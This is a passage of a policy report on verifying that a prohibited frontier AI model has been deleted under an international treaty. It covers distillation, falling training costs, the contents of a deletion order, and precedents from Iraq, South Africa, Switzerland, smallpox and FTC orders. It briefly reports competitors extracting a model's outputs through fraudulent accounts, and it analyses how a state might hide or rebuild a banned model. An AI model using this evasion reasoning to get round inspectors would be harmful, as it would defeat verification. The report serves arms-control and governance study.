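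The Chinese company DeepSeek trained existing Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. According to Epoch AI, the student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while R1 scored 79.8%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the student scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME and 33.8% on GPQA.

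Epoch AI says that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Stored as text, they take up roughly 16 GB, a sixtieth of the size of the example weights. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through this text with the larger student comes to

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations

Sixteen H100s, the largest group that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored, could do this in about a day and a half. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), distilling into a 32-billion-parameter model took 920 worked examples and a few hours on no more than 16 accelerators. Training such a model by reinforcement learning alone typically takes more than 64 accelerators for over 48 hours.

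These students were already capable models that somebody had paid to train. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), the student was Llama-3.2-3B, a much weaker model. Training it on reasoning from three commercial models raised its score on school mathematics problems from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH problems, it reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers without the reasoning.

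Sources disagree about how much distillation saves for a model with broad abilities. Anthropic, which was arguing for tighter controls on its competitors, says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that competitors can use distillation to acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it reduces the computing needed several-fold. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) is more sceptical. It says that a teacher model's text gives a student model a useful start in a new field, but that a long process of further training follows, and that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that Chinese companies would not slow down much without distillation.

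A fivefold saving, consistent with Epoch AI's guess, would shorten the 146 days to 29. The savings are larger for a narrow skill, so saved text may matter most when the treaty banned the model for one ability, such as hacking.

A prover that expects a deletion order can also collect the text quickly. For *Compress-Distill* (2026), a teacher answered 345,383 questions in 43.5 hours on eight H100s. Training 55 students then took a total of 281 H100-hours. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that distillation needs more compute than ordinary training if the developer has to train the teacher first, but can need less if the teacher already exists, as it does for the owner of a prohibited model.

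If the model has served customers, some of the text it generated is outside the prover's control. Anthropic says three Chinese companies collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An honest prover couldn't delete such a collection and may not know it exists.

### How quickly training gets cheaper

Better algorithms and better data reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability. If it falls by a factor r every year, then after t years the repeat on 100,000 H100s takes

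146 / rᵗ days

With r = 3, that comes to 49 days after one year and 16 days after two. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of r near 3, including a guess of fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two analyses from December 2025 give higher rates.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, C. They then assumed that

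C = k log F + b

F is the computing used in training, k measures how much capability rises with more computing, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for the same capability fell each year by a factor of

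e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which is based on only 12 models. Llama 2 alone would give a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

MIRI estimates how fast the computing needed to reach a given capability falls, without estimating k. For each of a series of capability levels, it finds the models that reached the level with less computing than any earlier model and fits a line through them. The median of these lines is a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, MIRI settles on 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold. As a check, it compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, and used about a tenth of the computing, which is equivalent to a fall of roughly 40-fold a year.

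MIRI's method is sensitive to individual models, and it produced an absurd rate of 30,000-fold at one capability level. Critics also point out that developers increasingly tune models to the tests. Newer models may also use more computing per answer, which shifts some of the computing from training to use. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

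The two analyses also treat distilled models differently. Ho and colleagues exclude them because a student's training compute doesn't include the compute that went into its teacher. MIRI includes them because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. For a deleted model, MIRI's choice fits better if the prover still has text the teacher generated or can use another strong model, and Ho and colleagues' choice fits better otherwise. This difference may not explain much of the gap between their results, however, since MIRI notes that Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included distilled models.

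The rates have very different consequences after only two years.

| Yearly fall | Source | Operations needed after two years | Time on 100,000 H100s | Years until the run needs under 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Lower estimates | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 16 days | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 4 days | 3.5 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 5 × 10²⁴ | 35 hours | 2.7 |
| 20-fold | MIRI, overall view | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 9 hours | 2.1 |
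| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1 hour | 1.5 |

In practice, nobody could finish such a run in an hour, because each training step has to wait for the previous one. The bottom row is easier to understand as a number of chips, since 28 H100s could do the work in 146 days. The last column shows when the run would fall below the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. From then on, the prover could openly ask for permission to rebuild the model, unless the treaty lowered the limit or banned the model because of its abilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors would have to monitor a growing share of the world's computing power.

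### What a deletion order would have to list

If a deletion order named only the final weights, the prover could rebuild the model in about two weeks. A useful order would also have to cover everything that makes rebuilding faster.

| Item | What it saves the prover | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and checkpoints | Up to about 90% of the computing | Declared copies, against hashes logged during a monitored run |
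| Students of the deleted model | All of the retraining, if a student has the banned ability | The abilities of declared models |
| Saved answers and reasoning | Perhaps most of the computing | Declared files only |
| Selected training data and reinforcement-learning tasks | The work of collecting and cleaning them | Declared files only |
| Code, settings and logs | Much of the experimentation | Declared files only |
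| What the staff know | Much of the experimentation | Where people work and what they say in interviews |

Checkpoints from a monitored run are the easiest to verify because the log shows which ones existed, though inspectors still can't rule out other copies. Student models are harder to verify because training one takes so little computing that a monitor may never notice it. Some students reveal their origin in what they write. Lambert, for example, says Chinese models call themselves Claude because their developers trained them on Claude's text. But Denain and Wu note that a model could also pick up this habit from AI-written text on the web, and a prover could remove the teacher's name from the training data.

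The training data may be the most valuable item after the weights. Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for much of the fall in training costs. The data is also the hardest item to give up. The prover uses the same data, code and often the same base model for permitted models, so an order covering all of them would shut down much of its legal work. The order should also require inspectors to seal the data and checkpoints, and to destroy them only after testing the surrendered file.

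Nobody can make engineers forget what they know, and a text file of a few gigabytes is even easier to hide than the weights. Listing items that inspectors can't check still makes sense, because an employee who finds a forbidden archive then has a clear violation to report. But when the verifier estimates how soon the prover could rebuild the model, it should assume that the prover has kept all of these items.

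### Whether a delay is enough

Deletion achieves little without limits on chips. A prover with 100,000 accelerators can rebuild the model in 146 days, or in 13 days if it has kept the base model, even if training still takes as much compute as before.

With chip controls, deletion buys much more time. If the prover can hide only 1,000 H100s, repeating the run with today's methods would take 40 years. It would do better to wait for training to get cheaper and then start. If it waits t years, it has the model back after

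t + 40 / rᵗ years

If the prover starts at the best date, rebuilding takes 4.4 years with a threefold yearly fall, or 2.2 years if the base model survives. The corresponding times are 2.9 and 1.6 years for a sixfold fall, 1.9 and 1.1 for 20-fold, and 1.5 and 0.9 for 60-fold. At Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, destroying the base model and checkpoints therefore delays rebuilding by about 16 months.

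Chip controls might also slow the fall in the computing needed to rebuild a model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites a review that found that the largest past advances took a lot of computing to develop and test. Scher and colleagues would also ban much of the research itself. If the fall slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the prover with 1,000 chips would need more than nine years to rebuild the model. AI systems that do AI research could instead speed up the fall, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns.

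A delay of two or three years may be enough for the verifier. In that time, inspectors could install network taps, locate undeclared chips and close the exemptions for small groups, while defenders repair the weaknesses that a hacking model would exploit. Replacing the world's accelerators with treaty-grade hardware would probably take longer. Petrie and Aarne expected it to take 3.7 to 7.9 years.

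Inspectors could also detect the rebuilding while it is under way. At the sixfold rate, the run on 1,000 hidden chips lasts about 29 weeks. If intelligence agencies have a 2% chance of noticing it in any given week, they have a 44% chance of catching it before it finishes.

The delay matters much less if other developers keep training models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A state that deleted its leading model while others kept training might therefore be able to download an equally capable one before finishing the 146-day repeat. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple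 of years.

Making a model harder to rebuild also makes a hidden copy more valuable. A prover has little reason to risk hiding a copy if it could retrain the model in two weeks, but a strong reason if it would have to wait three years.

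## What past disarmament and deletion orders show

No state has yet had to prove that it deleted a frontier model, so most of the methods described so far have only been proposed or tested in laboratories. But governments have often claimed to have destroyed other dangerous things, and their rivals have had to decide whether to believe them. Five cases are close enough to be useful: missiles and nerve agents in Iraq, nuclear devices in South Africa, bomb designs on Swiss computers, the smallpox virus, and AI models that American regulators ordered companies to delete.

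### Iraq's secret destruction

After losing the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had to declare its long-range missiles and its chemical and biological weapons so that UN inspectors could supervise their destruction. It declared only some of them. That summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest, along with many of the records, and did not tell the inspectors until March 1992. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq had held back two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons.

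No outsider had watched the destruction, so the inspectors had to reconstruct it from the wreckage. They did this well for the Scud missiles. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) describes how they dug up the remains and compared the serial numbers with those provided by the supplier, the Soviet Union. By 1997 they had accounted for 817 of the 819 operational Scuds that Iraq had imported. This worked because the serial numbers survived in the wreckage and someone other than Iraq had a list of them.

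Most of the other items either had no such list or left too few remains to check. The first UN inspectorate, UNSCOM (1999), reported that it had found no trace of about 50 missile warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed. Iraq also said it had disposed of more than 500 tonnes of missile propellant, but produced no inventory. UNSCOM could account for only about half of the roughly 1,000 aerial bombs that Iraq claimed to have blown up, because the explosions had damaged them so badly. For biological weapons, UNSCOM had no reliable figures for how much Iraq had made or destroyed, so it could not compare the two.

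Iraq's lies made all of this worse. It first said it had done only laboratory research on the nerve agent VX, then admitted in 1996 to having made 3.9 tons. After the head of its weapons industries, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan in 1995, Iraq handed over a large collection of documents, which showed that it had misled UNSCOM for four years. UNSCOM had to withdraw favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council, and from then on it wanted documents or physical evidence for everything. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* says that the early falsehoods made it almost impossible for Iraq to remove the suspicion that it was hiding more.

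By August 1998 Iraq was arguing that UNSCOM should either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled the most important information and the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for disclosure. That was a reasonable answer, but it left Iraq having to prove a negative, which UNMOVIC later called a recipe for "unending inspections".

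Inspectors returned in late 2002, and Iraq cooperated far more fully because it was trying to avoid an invasion. Robert Kelley, a former senior IAEA inspector in Iraq, describes one of the last searches in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023). Inspectors visited trading companies in Baghdad and copied their hard drives bit by bit. They computed a hash of each drive and left a second copy with the Iraqis under seal, so that either side could expose tampering. The files showed that some suspicious aluminium tubes were for rockets rather than uranium centrifuges, and some ring magnets were for loudspeakers. The war began within weeks. American investigators later found sealed drives in Baghdad, and the IAEA never got them back.

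The answer came only after the United States had occupied Iraq, when the Iraq Survey Group, a mostly American team, could question imprisoned officials and read captured files. The group concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes one day, but that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991". It found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scuds. A few doubts remained, including about 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent that Iraq said it had lost. UNMOVIC notes that former officials gave the Survey Group conflicting accounts of whether Iraq had kept about 500 of them. This mattered because similar shells that UNSCOM tested in 1998 still contained mustard of 94% to 97% purity after seven years.

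Iraq's central claim, that it no longer had these weapons, was therefore broadly true for most of the time it was trying to prove it. The Project on Defense Alternatives says that confidence was highest in the items that UN teams had destroyed, removed or made harmless themselves. If Iraq had invited inspectors to watch it destroy the weapons in 1991, it would have had far less to explain, though they would still have wondered whether it had shown them everything.

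### Correct and complete declarations in South Africa

South Africa also destroyed most of its weapon records, and the weapons themselves before any inspector saw them, but the world came to believe that it had disarmed. It signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in September 1991 and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. It was not required to say what the uranium had been for, and did not. In March 1993, President de Klerk announced that the country had built nuclear devices and dismantled them. According to *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), the announcement prompted the IAEA to add nuclear weapons experts to a team that had been checking the uranium since November 1991.

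The IAEA distinguishes between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is correct if the listed material is where the state says it is, in the stated form and amount, and complete if the state has left nothing off the list. If a state declares 400 kg of enriched uranium and inspectors weigh 400 kg, the declaration is correct. If the state has another 50 kg hidden elsewhere, the declaration is incomplete, and inspectors can't discover this by weighing the declared 400 kg.

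Until 1991, IAEA inspectors checked that states' declarations were correct and tacitly assumed they were complete. For South Africa, the agency's member states asked it to verify both, and assessing completeness has since become routine. The IAEA says it cannot assess completeness effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state. For AI models, checking correctness corresponds to showing that the surrendered file is the right one and that the declared machines no longer hold it, while checking completeness corresponds to showing that no undeclared copies remain.

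Uranium has a property that makes completeness much easier to check. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium and separates it into a small amount of product, rich in the isotope uranium-235, and a large amount of waste. It neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the quantity that goes in has to come out again. If F is the mass of uranium fed in, and x stands for the share of uranium-235 in the feed (f), the product (p) and the waste (w), the mass of the product is

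P = F × (x_f − x_w) / (x_p − x_w)

Suppose a plant's records show that it took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and produced material enriched to 90%, leaving 0.40% in the waste. It must have made

100,000 kg × (0.00711 − 0.0040) / (0.90 − 0.0040) = 347 kg

If the owner declares only 290 kg, inspectors know to look for another 57 kg, about as much as one of South Africa's devices contained. But the result depends heavily on old measurements. If the waste contained 0.35%, the plant made 403 kg, and a further 56 kg is missing, about enough for a second device.

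South Africa's plants had run for years, so inspectors needed access to closed buildings, old operating logs and accounts. According to Kelley, they spent hundreds of person-days reconciling the uranium figures and only about 30 in the field checking the claims about the weapons. The figures in each log had to fit other records, such as those of electricity use and the analysis of stored waste. In 1993 the IAEA reported that the declared stock was consistent with what the plants could have produced.

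South Africa's conduct filled some of the gaps. It invited inspectors to any site connected with the programme and considered requests to see other places case by case. Kelley says it granted every request. The two sides had agreed in advance that inspectors would not investigate foreign suppliers or military delivery systems. Inspectors once unexpectedly found traces of enriched uranium at a firing site, which might have wrecked their confidence, but they determined that the traces were contamination from a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched uranium.

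Verification took a long time. Inspectors understood the scope of the dismantling within six months and finished verifying the original declaration by 1995, but they monitored certain machine tools until 2004. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use or properly accounted for. By then it had lost many of its inspection files, including some that it found again and shredded in 2008.

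The conclusion also covered less than it may seem to. NonPro Archive's *South Africa* (2023) records that South Africa said it had destroyed the programme's drawings and computer software as well as the weapon components. A uranium balance could not confirm this. Other governments could accept the doubt because the designs were simple and anyone who had kept a drawing would still have needed enriched uranium, which the IAEA was counting.

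### Bomb designs on Swiss computers

The closest parallel to a prohibited model is a set of files containing drawings and instructions for a nuclear bomb, which Libya turned out to have when it gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. The files came from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology to several countries, including Libya. The head of the IAEA at first wanted to destroy the files in Libya under supervision, but then agreed to hand them to a nuclear weapon state, which could study them as evidence. Kelley says the question of whether Libya had given up its only copies is "impossible to answer".

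The same question arose in Switzerland, where investigators had seized papers and computers from the engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, who had worked for Khan. Press reports put the data at more than 1,000 gigabytes, about the size of the one-terabyte example model. The files included detailed plans for nuclear weapons. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the seized material destroyed, and officials destroyed it under IAEA supervision. The president, Pascal Couchepin, announced the destruction in May 2008 and said that the plans must not reach terrorists or another state.

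In December 2008, Swiss prosecutors found copies of some of the same documents in their own archive. The copies filled 39 folders and included roughly 100 pages on weapon design. Investigators had evidently made them as working copies during the criminal case, and nobody had included them in the destruction. The government that ordered the destruction did not know about them. The claim that the files were gone was false for more than a year, even though the government did not want to keep them and the IAEA had watched the destruction.

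The discovery led to another dispute, in which the government wanted to destroy the pages on weapon design and keep the rest under guard, while the magistrate in charge of the case wanted access to the evidence. A parliamentary committee had already criticised the original destruction, arguing that Switzerland could have stored the material securely until the trial. The three Tinners accepted convictions in 2012 under a shortened procedure, without a full trial of the evidence. A prohibited AI model would also be evidence of a violation, so someone in a dispute over it would probably have a legitimate reason to copy it.

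The archive held only the copies that the Swiss authorities could reach. In 2008 the IAEA reported that much of the Khan network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to spread. The network had members and customers in several countries, and any of them could have copied the designs before the Swiss seized the computers. No one has established whether they did. The supervised destruction showed only that particular disks and papers no longer existed, just as a perfect wipe of an AI cluster would show only that the copies on that cluster were gone.

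Governments have handled the missing files much as they handled South Africa's drawings. They watch for the enrichment plants, special metals and explosives tests needed to turn a design into a weapon. A copied AI model needs only a few accelerators to run, and these are sold commercially.

### Smallpox in two repositories and a forgotten box

The smallpox virus can be copied, as model weights can, so one vial is as dangerous as a large stock. After the last natural case in 1977, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the dozens of laboratories that held the virus to destroy their samples or send them to an approved centre. In 1978, a leak from one of these laboratories, in Birmingham, England, killed a woman, which gave the others a strong reason to comply. By the mid-1980s only two official repositories remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

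WHO teams regularly inspect the two repositories for safety and security. Elsewhere, the WHO has had to rely largely on reports from governments and laboratories. By 2014, the United States had told the world for three decades, and believed, that it kept all its smallpox in Atlanta. In July of that year, a scientist clearing out a cold room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found a box of vials from about the 1950s, six of them labelled as smallpox. Tests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found live virus in two of the six.

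Ken Alibek, a former senior manager in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox by the ton as a weapon while it was the official custodian of the other repository. Outsiders have not been able to confirm everything he said. If he was right, one of the two states that the WHO had trusted with the official samples was hiding a much larger stock elsewhere, and regular visits to its well-run store did not reveal it.

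WHO members have argued since the 1980s about whether to destroy the two remaining collections, and have repeatedly postponed destruction. Supporters of destruction point to the risk of a leak or theft. Opponents want to keep live virus for testing the drugs and vaccines the world would need if somebody else had kept a secret stock. The vials found in 2014 helped both sides, because they showed that forgotten stocks were a real danger and that destroying the official ones would not remove it.

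Meanwhile, destroying the virus was becoming less useful. Scientists published its complete genetic sequence in the 1990s. The sequence's roughly 186,000 letters take two bits each to store, so it fits into 47 kilobytes, about a twenty-millionth of the size of the example model. In 2018 a Canadian team reported building horsepox, a related virus with a slightly longer sequence, from pieces of DNA ordered by post for roughly $100,000. A WHO advisory group had already concluded in 2015 that, because of such techniques, nobody could ever entirely rule out the return of smallpox.

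Destroying the stocks would now delay a capable laboratory rather than stop it. Controls have therefore shifted to DNA synthesis, and many companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous virus. If an AI model's data and training methods survive, deleting the model would likewise delay its re-creation rather than prevent it.

### American orders to delete AI models

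Commercial law is the only field in which anyone has ordered the deletion of AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began issuing such orders in 2019. When a company has trained a model on data it obtained or used unlawfully, the FTC may require it to delete the model as well as the data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to the case of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had used data about Facebook users.

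In 2015 Facebook learned that an app developer had passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, and demanded confirmation that everybody involved had destroyed it. Cambridge Analytica falsely certified that it had done so. In March 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed, and Facebook admitted that it had received similar reports. The FTC issued its order in November 2019, after Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt. The order covered any algorithms or equations that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data.

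Later orders applied the remedy to companies that were still operating.

| Company and year | What it had done, according to the FTC | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo storage app (2021) | Trained face recognition on users' pictures without proper consent | The photos of users who had closed their accounts, and the models trained on users' photos |
| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Collected data from children through a diet app without their parents' permission | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
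| Ring, a maker of home cameras (2023) | Let staff view customers' private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Certain videos, and the models and algorithms derived from them |
| Rite Aid, a chain of pharmacies (2023) | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images and any models built from them |

The usual check on a deletion order is a sworn statement. Everalbum, for example, had 90 days to delete its models and confirm in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The FTC did not ask for further proof of erasure. A company under such an order must keep records and answer the FTC's questions, often for 20 years. It risks fines of more than $50,000 for each violation, and a manager who lies under oath risks prison. Former employees can report a hidden copy without having to leave the country.

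This may well be enough for most companies. A face-recognition model is rarely worth risking prison for, and a company can often replace it. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that used none of its users' data. But no higher authority could prosecute a government that kept a prohibited model for military use, and that government might promote the official who signed the false statement.

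Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025 that no court had yet ruled on model deletion as a remedy. A federal court did enter the order against WW International, but the company had agreed to it. When Anthropic settled a copyright case with authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, it agreed to destroy its pirated copies of books but not its models.

The phrase "in whole or in part" in the FTC's orders is useful for a treaty because it would cover checkpoints, rounded versions and models trained on the deleted model's answers, but it would also cover much else. Wilf-Townsend calls it a "no bad bytes" rule and objects that a company could lose a valuable model because of a tiny share of its training data, whether or not that data had contributed anything. If a prohibited model's text had spread across the web, the rule could require the deletion of many permitted models, including those of other states. Wilf-Townsend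 proposes that courts weigh the company's guilt, the harm on each side and the available alternatives. Treaty drafters could set a threshold instead, for example by covering only models trained deliberately on the prohibited model's output.

### Where the confidence came from

Watching the destruction did less to convince other governments than one might expect. They accept South Africa's claim of destruction even though nobody watched it, but not Switzerland's, which the IAEA did watch.

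| Case | Who watched the destruction | Evidence from outside the owner's control | What settled the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Nobody, for the disputed weapons | Supplier's list of Scuds; defector; physical remains | Occupation of the country |
| South Africa | Nobody | Physical uranium, which had to match the production records | Years of access and matching records |
| Switzerland | The IAEA | None on earlier copying | Nothing |
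| Smallpox | Mostly the laboratories themselves | Almost none | Nothing |
| FTC orders | The company itself | Possible reports from employees | The FTC relies mainly on sworn statements |

Supervision did prevent new disputes. Nobody had to dig up the 48 missiles that Iraq destroyed in front of inspectors. Supervision also left a record that both sides accepted, provided that the inspectors wrote down what they had seen. Kelley recalls that inspectors in Iraq once asked about a building they had blown up themselves, and the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was. His first lesson for future inspections is not to destroy evidence before somebody has analysed it thoroughly.

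Where the inspectors succeeded, they relied mainly on records. South Africa's records came from the state under suspicion, which would ordinarily make them weak evidence. They were convincing because a forger would have had to change years of logs while keeping them consistent with each other and with the physical uranium and waste. The Scud list was convincing because Iraq couldn't alter it. Hashes logged throughout a monitored training run would have both strengths, because the prover couldn't change them later and its checkpoints would have to be consistent with them.

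Good conduct is harder to weigh as evidence. South Africa and, in 2003, Iraq both gave inspectors access, but many governments believed only South Africa. It had come forward voluntarily while ending apartheid and withdrawing from a regional war, so it had less reason to want a bomb. Iraq had lied for years and was cooperating under the threat of invasion. A state that was cheating carefully would also be polite to inspectors, so cooperation counts most when it gives them access to places and people that might expose a lie. A state that inspectors had caught in a covert training run would face the same distrust as Iraq, however honestly it behaved afterwards.

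### How weights differ from uranium

AI weights lack the properties that made uranium and missiles traceable. The amount of uranium-235 that enters a plant limits how much can leave it, so inspectors can use a shortfall to work out how much to look for. Inspectors have no similar way to calculate the number of copies of a model from its training run.

Inspectors can still use the log to check production. If a site's chips and electricity could have supported only the declared training runs, inspectors can conclude that the site made no other large model. They could therefore check what nuclear inspectors call completeness for the list of runs, but not for the list of copies.

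Destroyed physical objects also leave traces. In Iraq, laboratories found breakdown products of VX on fragments of warheads that Iraq said had never held chemical agent. Inspectors can tell what a building was once used for from a few particles of enriched uranium on a wall. But they cannot tell whether an overwritten drive held the prohibited model, a decoy or unrelated files unless they recorded a hash before the drive was overwritten.

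*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. Many of the agency's tools depend on measuring nuclear material. Each nuclear site has to submit an itemised list of its material, and Krawec's equivalent is a list of a data centre's hardware, including its chips, memory and storage, but not its models. She rates this as hard to introduce soon because no international body exists to demand such lists. Methods that need no measurements, such as collecting news reports, scientific papers and shipping data, would be easier to copy, but they are more likely to reveal a data centre than a copy of model weights on a drive in a safe.

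Krawec thinks the IAEA works because it compares what a state declares with what inspectors find and what other sources report. The same method should work for AI training, where power records, chip sales and logged hashes all provide evidence about the same run. It works less well for copies of the weights, which may not show up in any of these sources.

The IAEA needed 19 years to get from South Africa's first declaration to its final conclusion, which was tolerable because enriched uranium stays dangerous and the agency was counting it throughout. A state deciding whether to delete its own best model in exchange for a rival's promise can't wait that long. Deletion may delay rebuilding by only two or three years, so building trust as slowly as in South Africa could take longer than the benefit lasts.

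An AI treaty could avoid the dispute over proof that Iraq and UNSCOM never resolved by listing, before any violation occurs, which logs, machines and people a state must make available after a deletion. UNSCOM drew up a short list of priority issues, such as the missing warheads and the mustard shells, only in June 1998, when Iraq had already destroyed much of the evidence. It said that settling them would considerably raise its confidence without amounting to a full accounting. Agreeing on a list in advance would also restrain a verifier who didn't want to be satisfied. According to Kelley, the United States was still pressing inspectors in 2003 to state publicly that issues in Iraq remained unsettled, even though these were minor and nobody was ever likely to resolve them.
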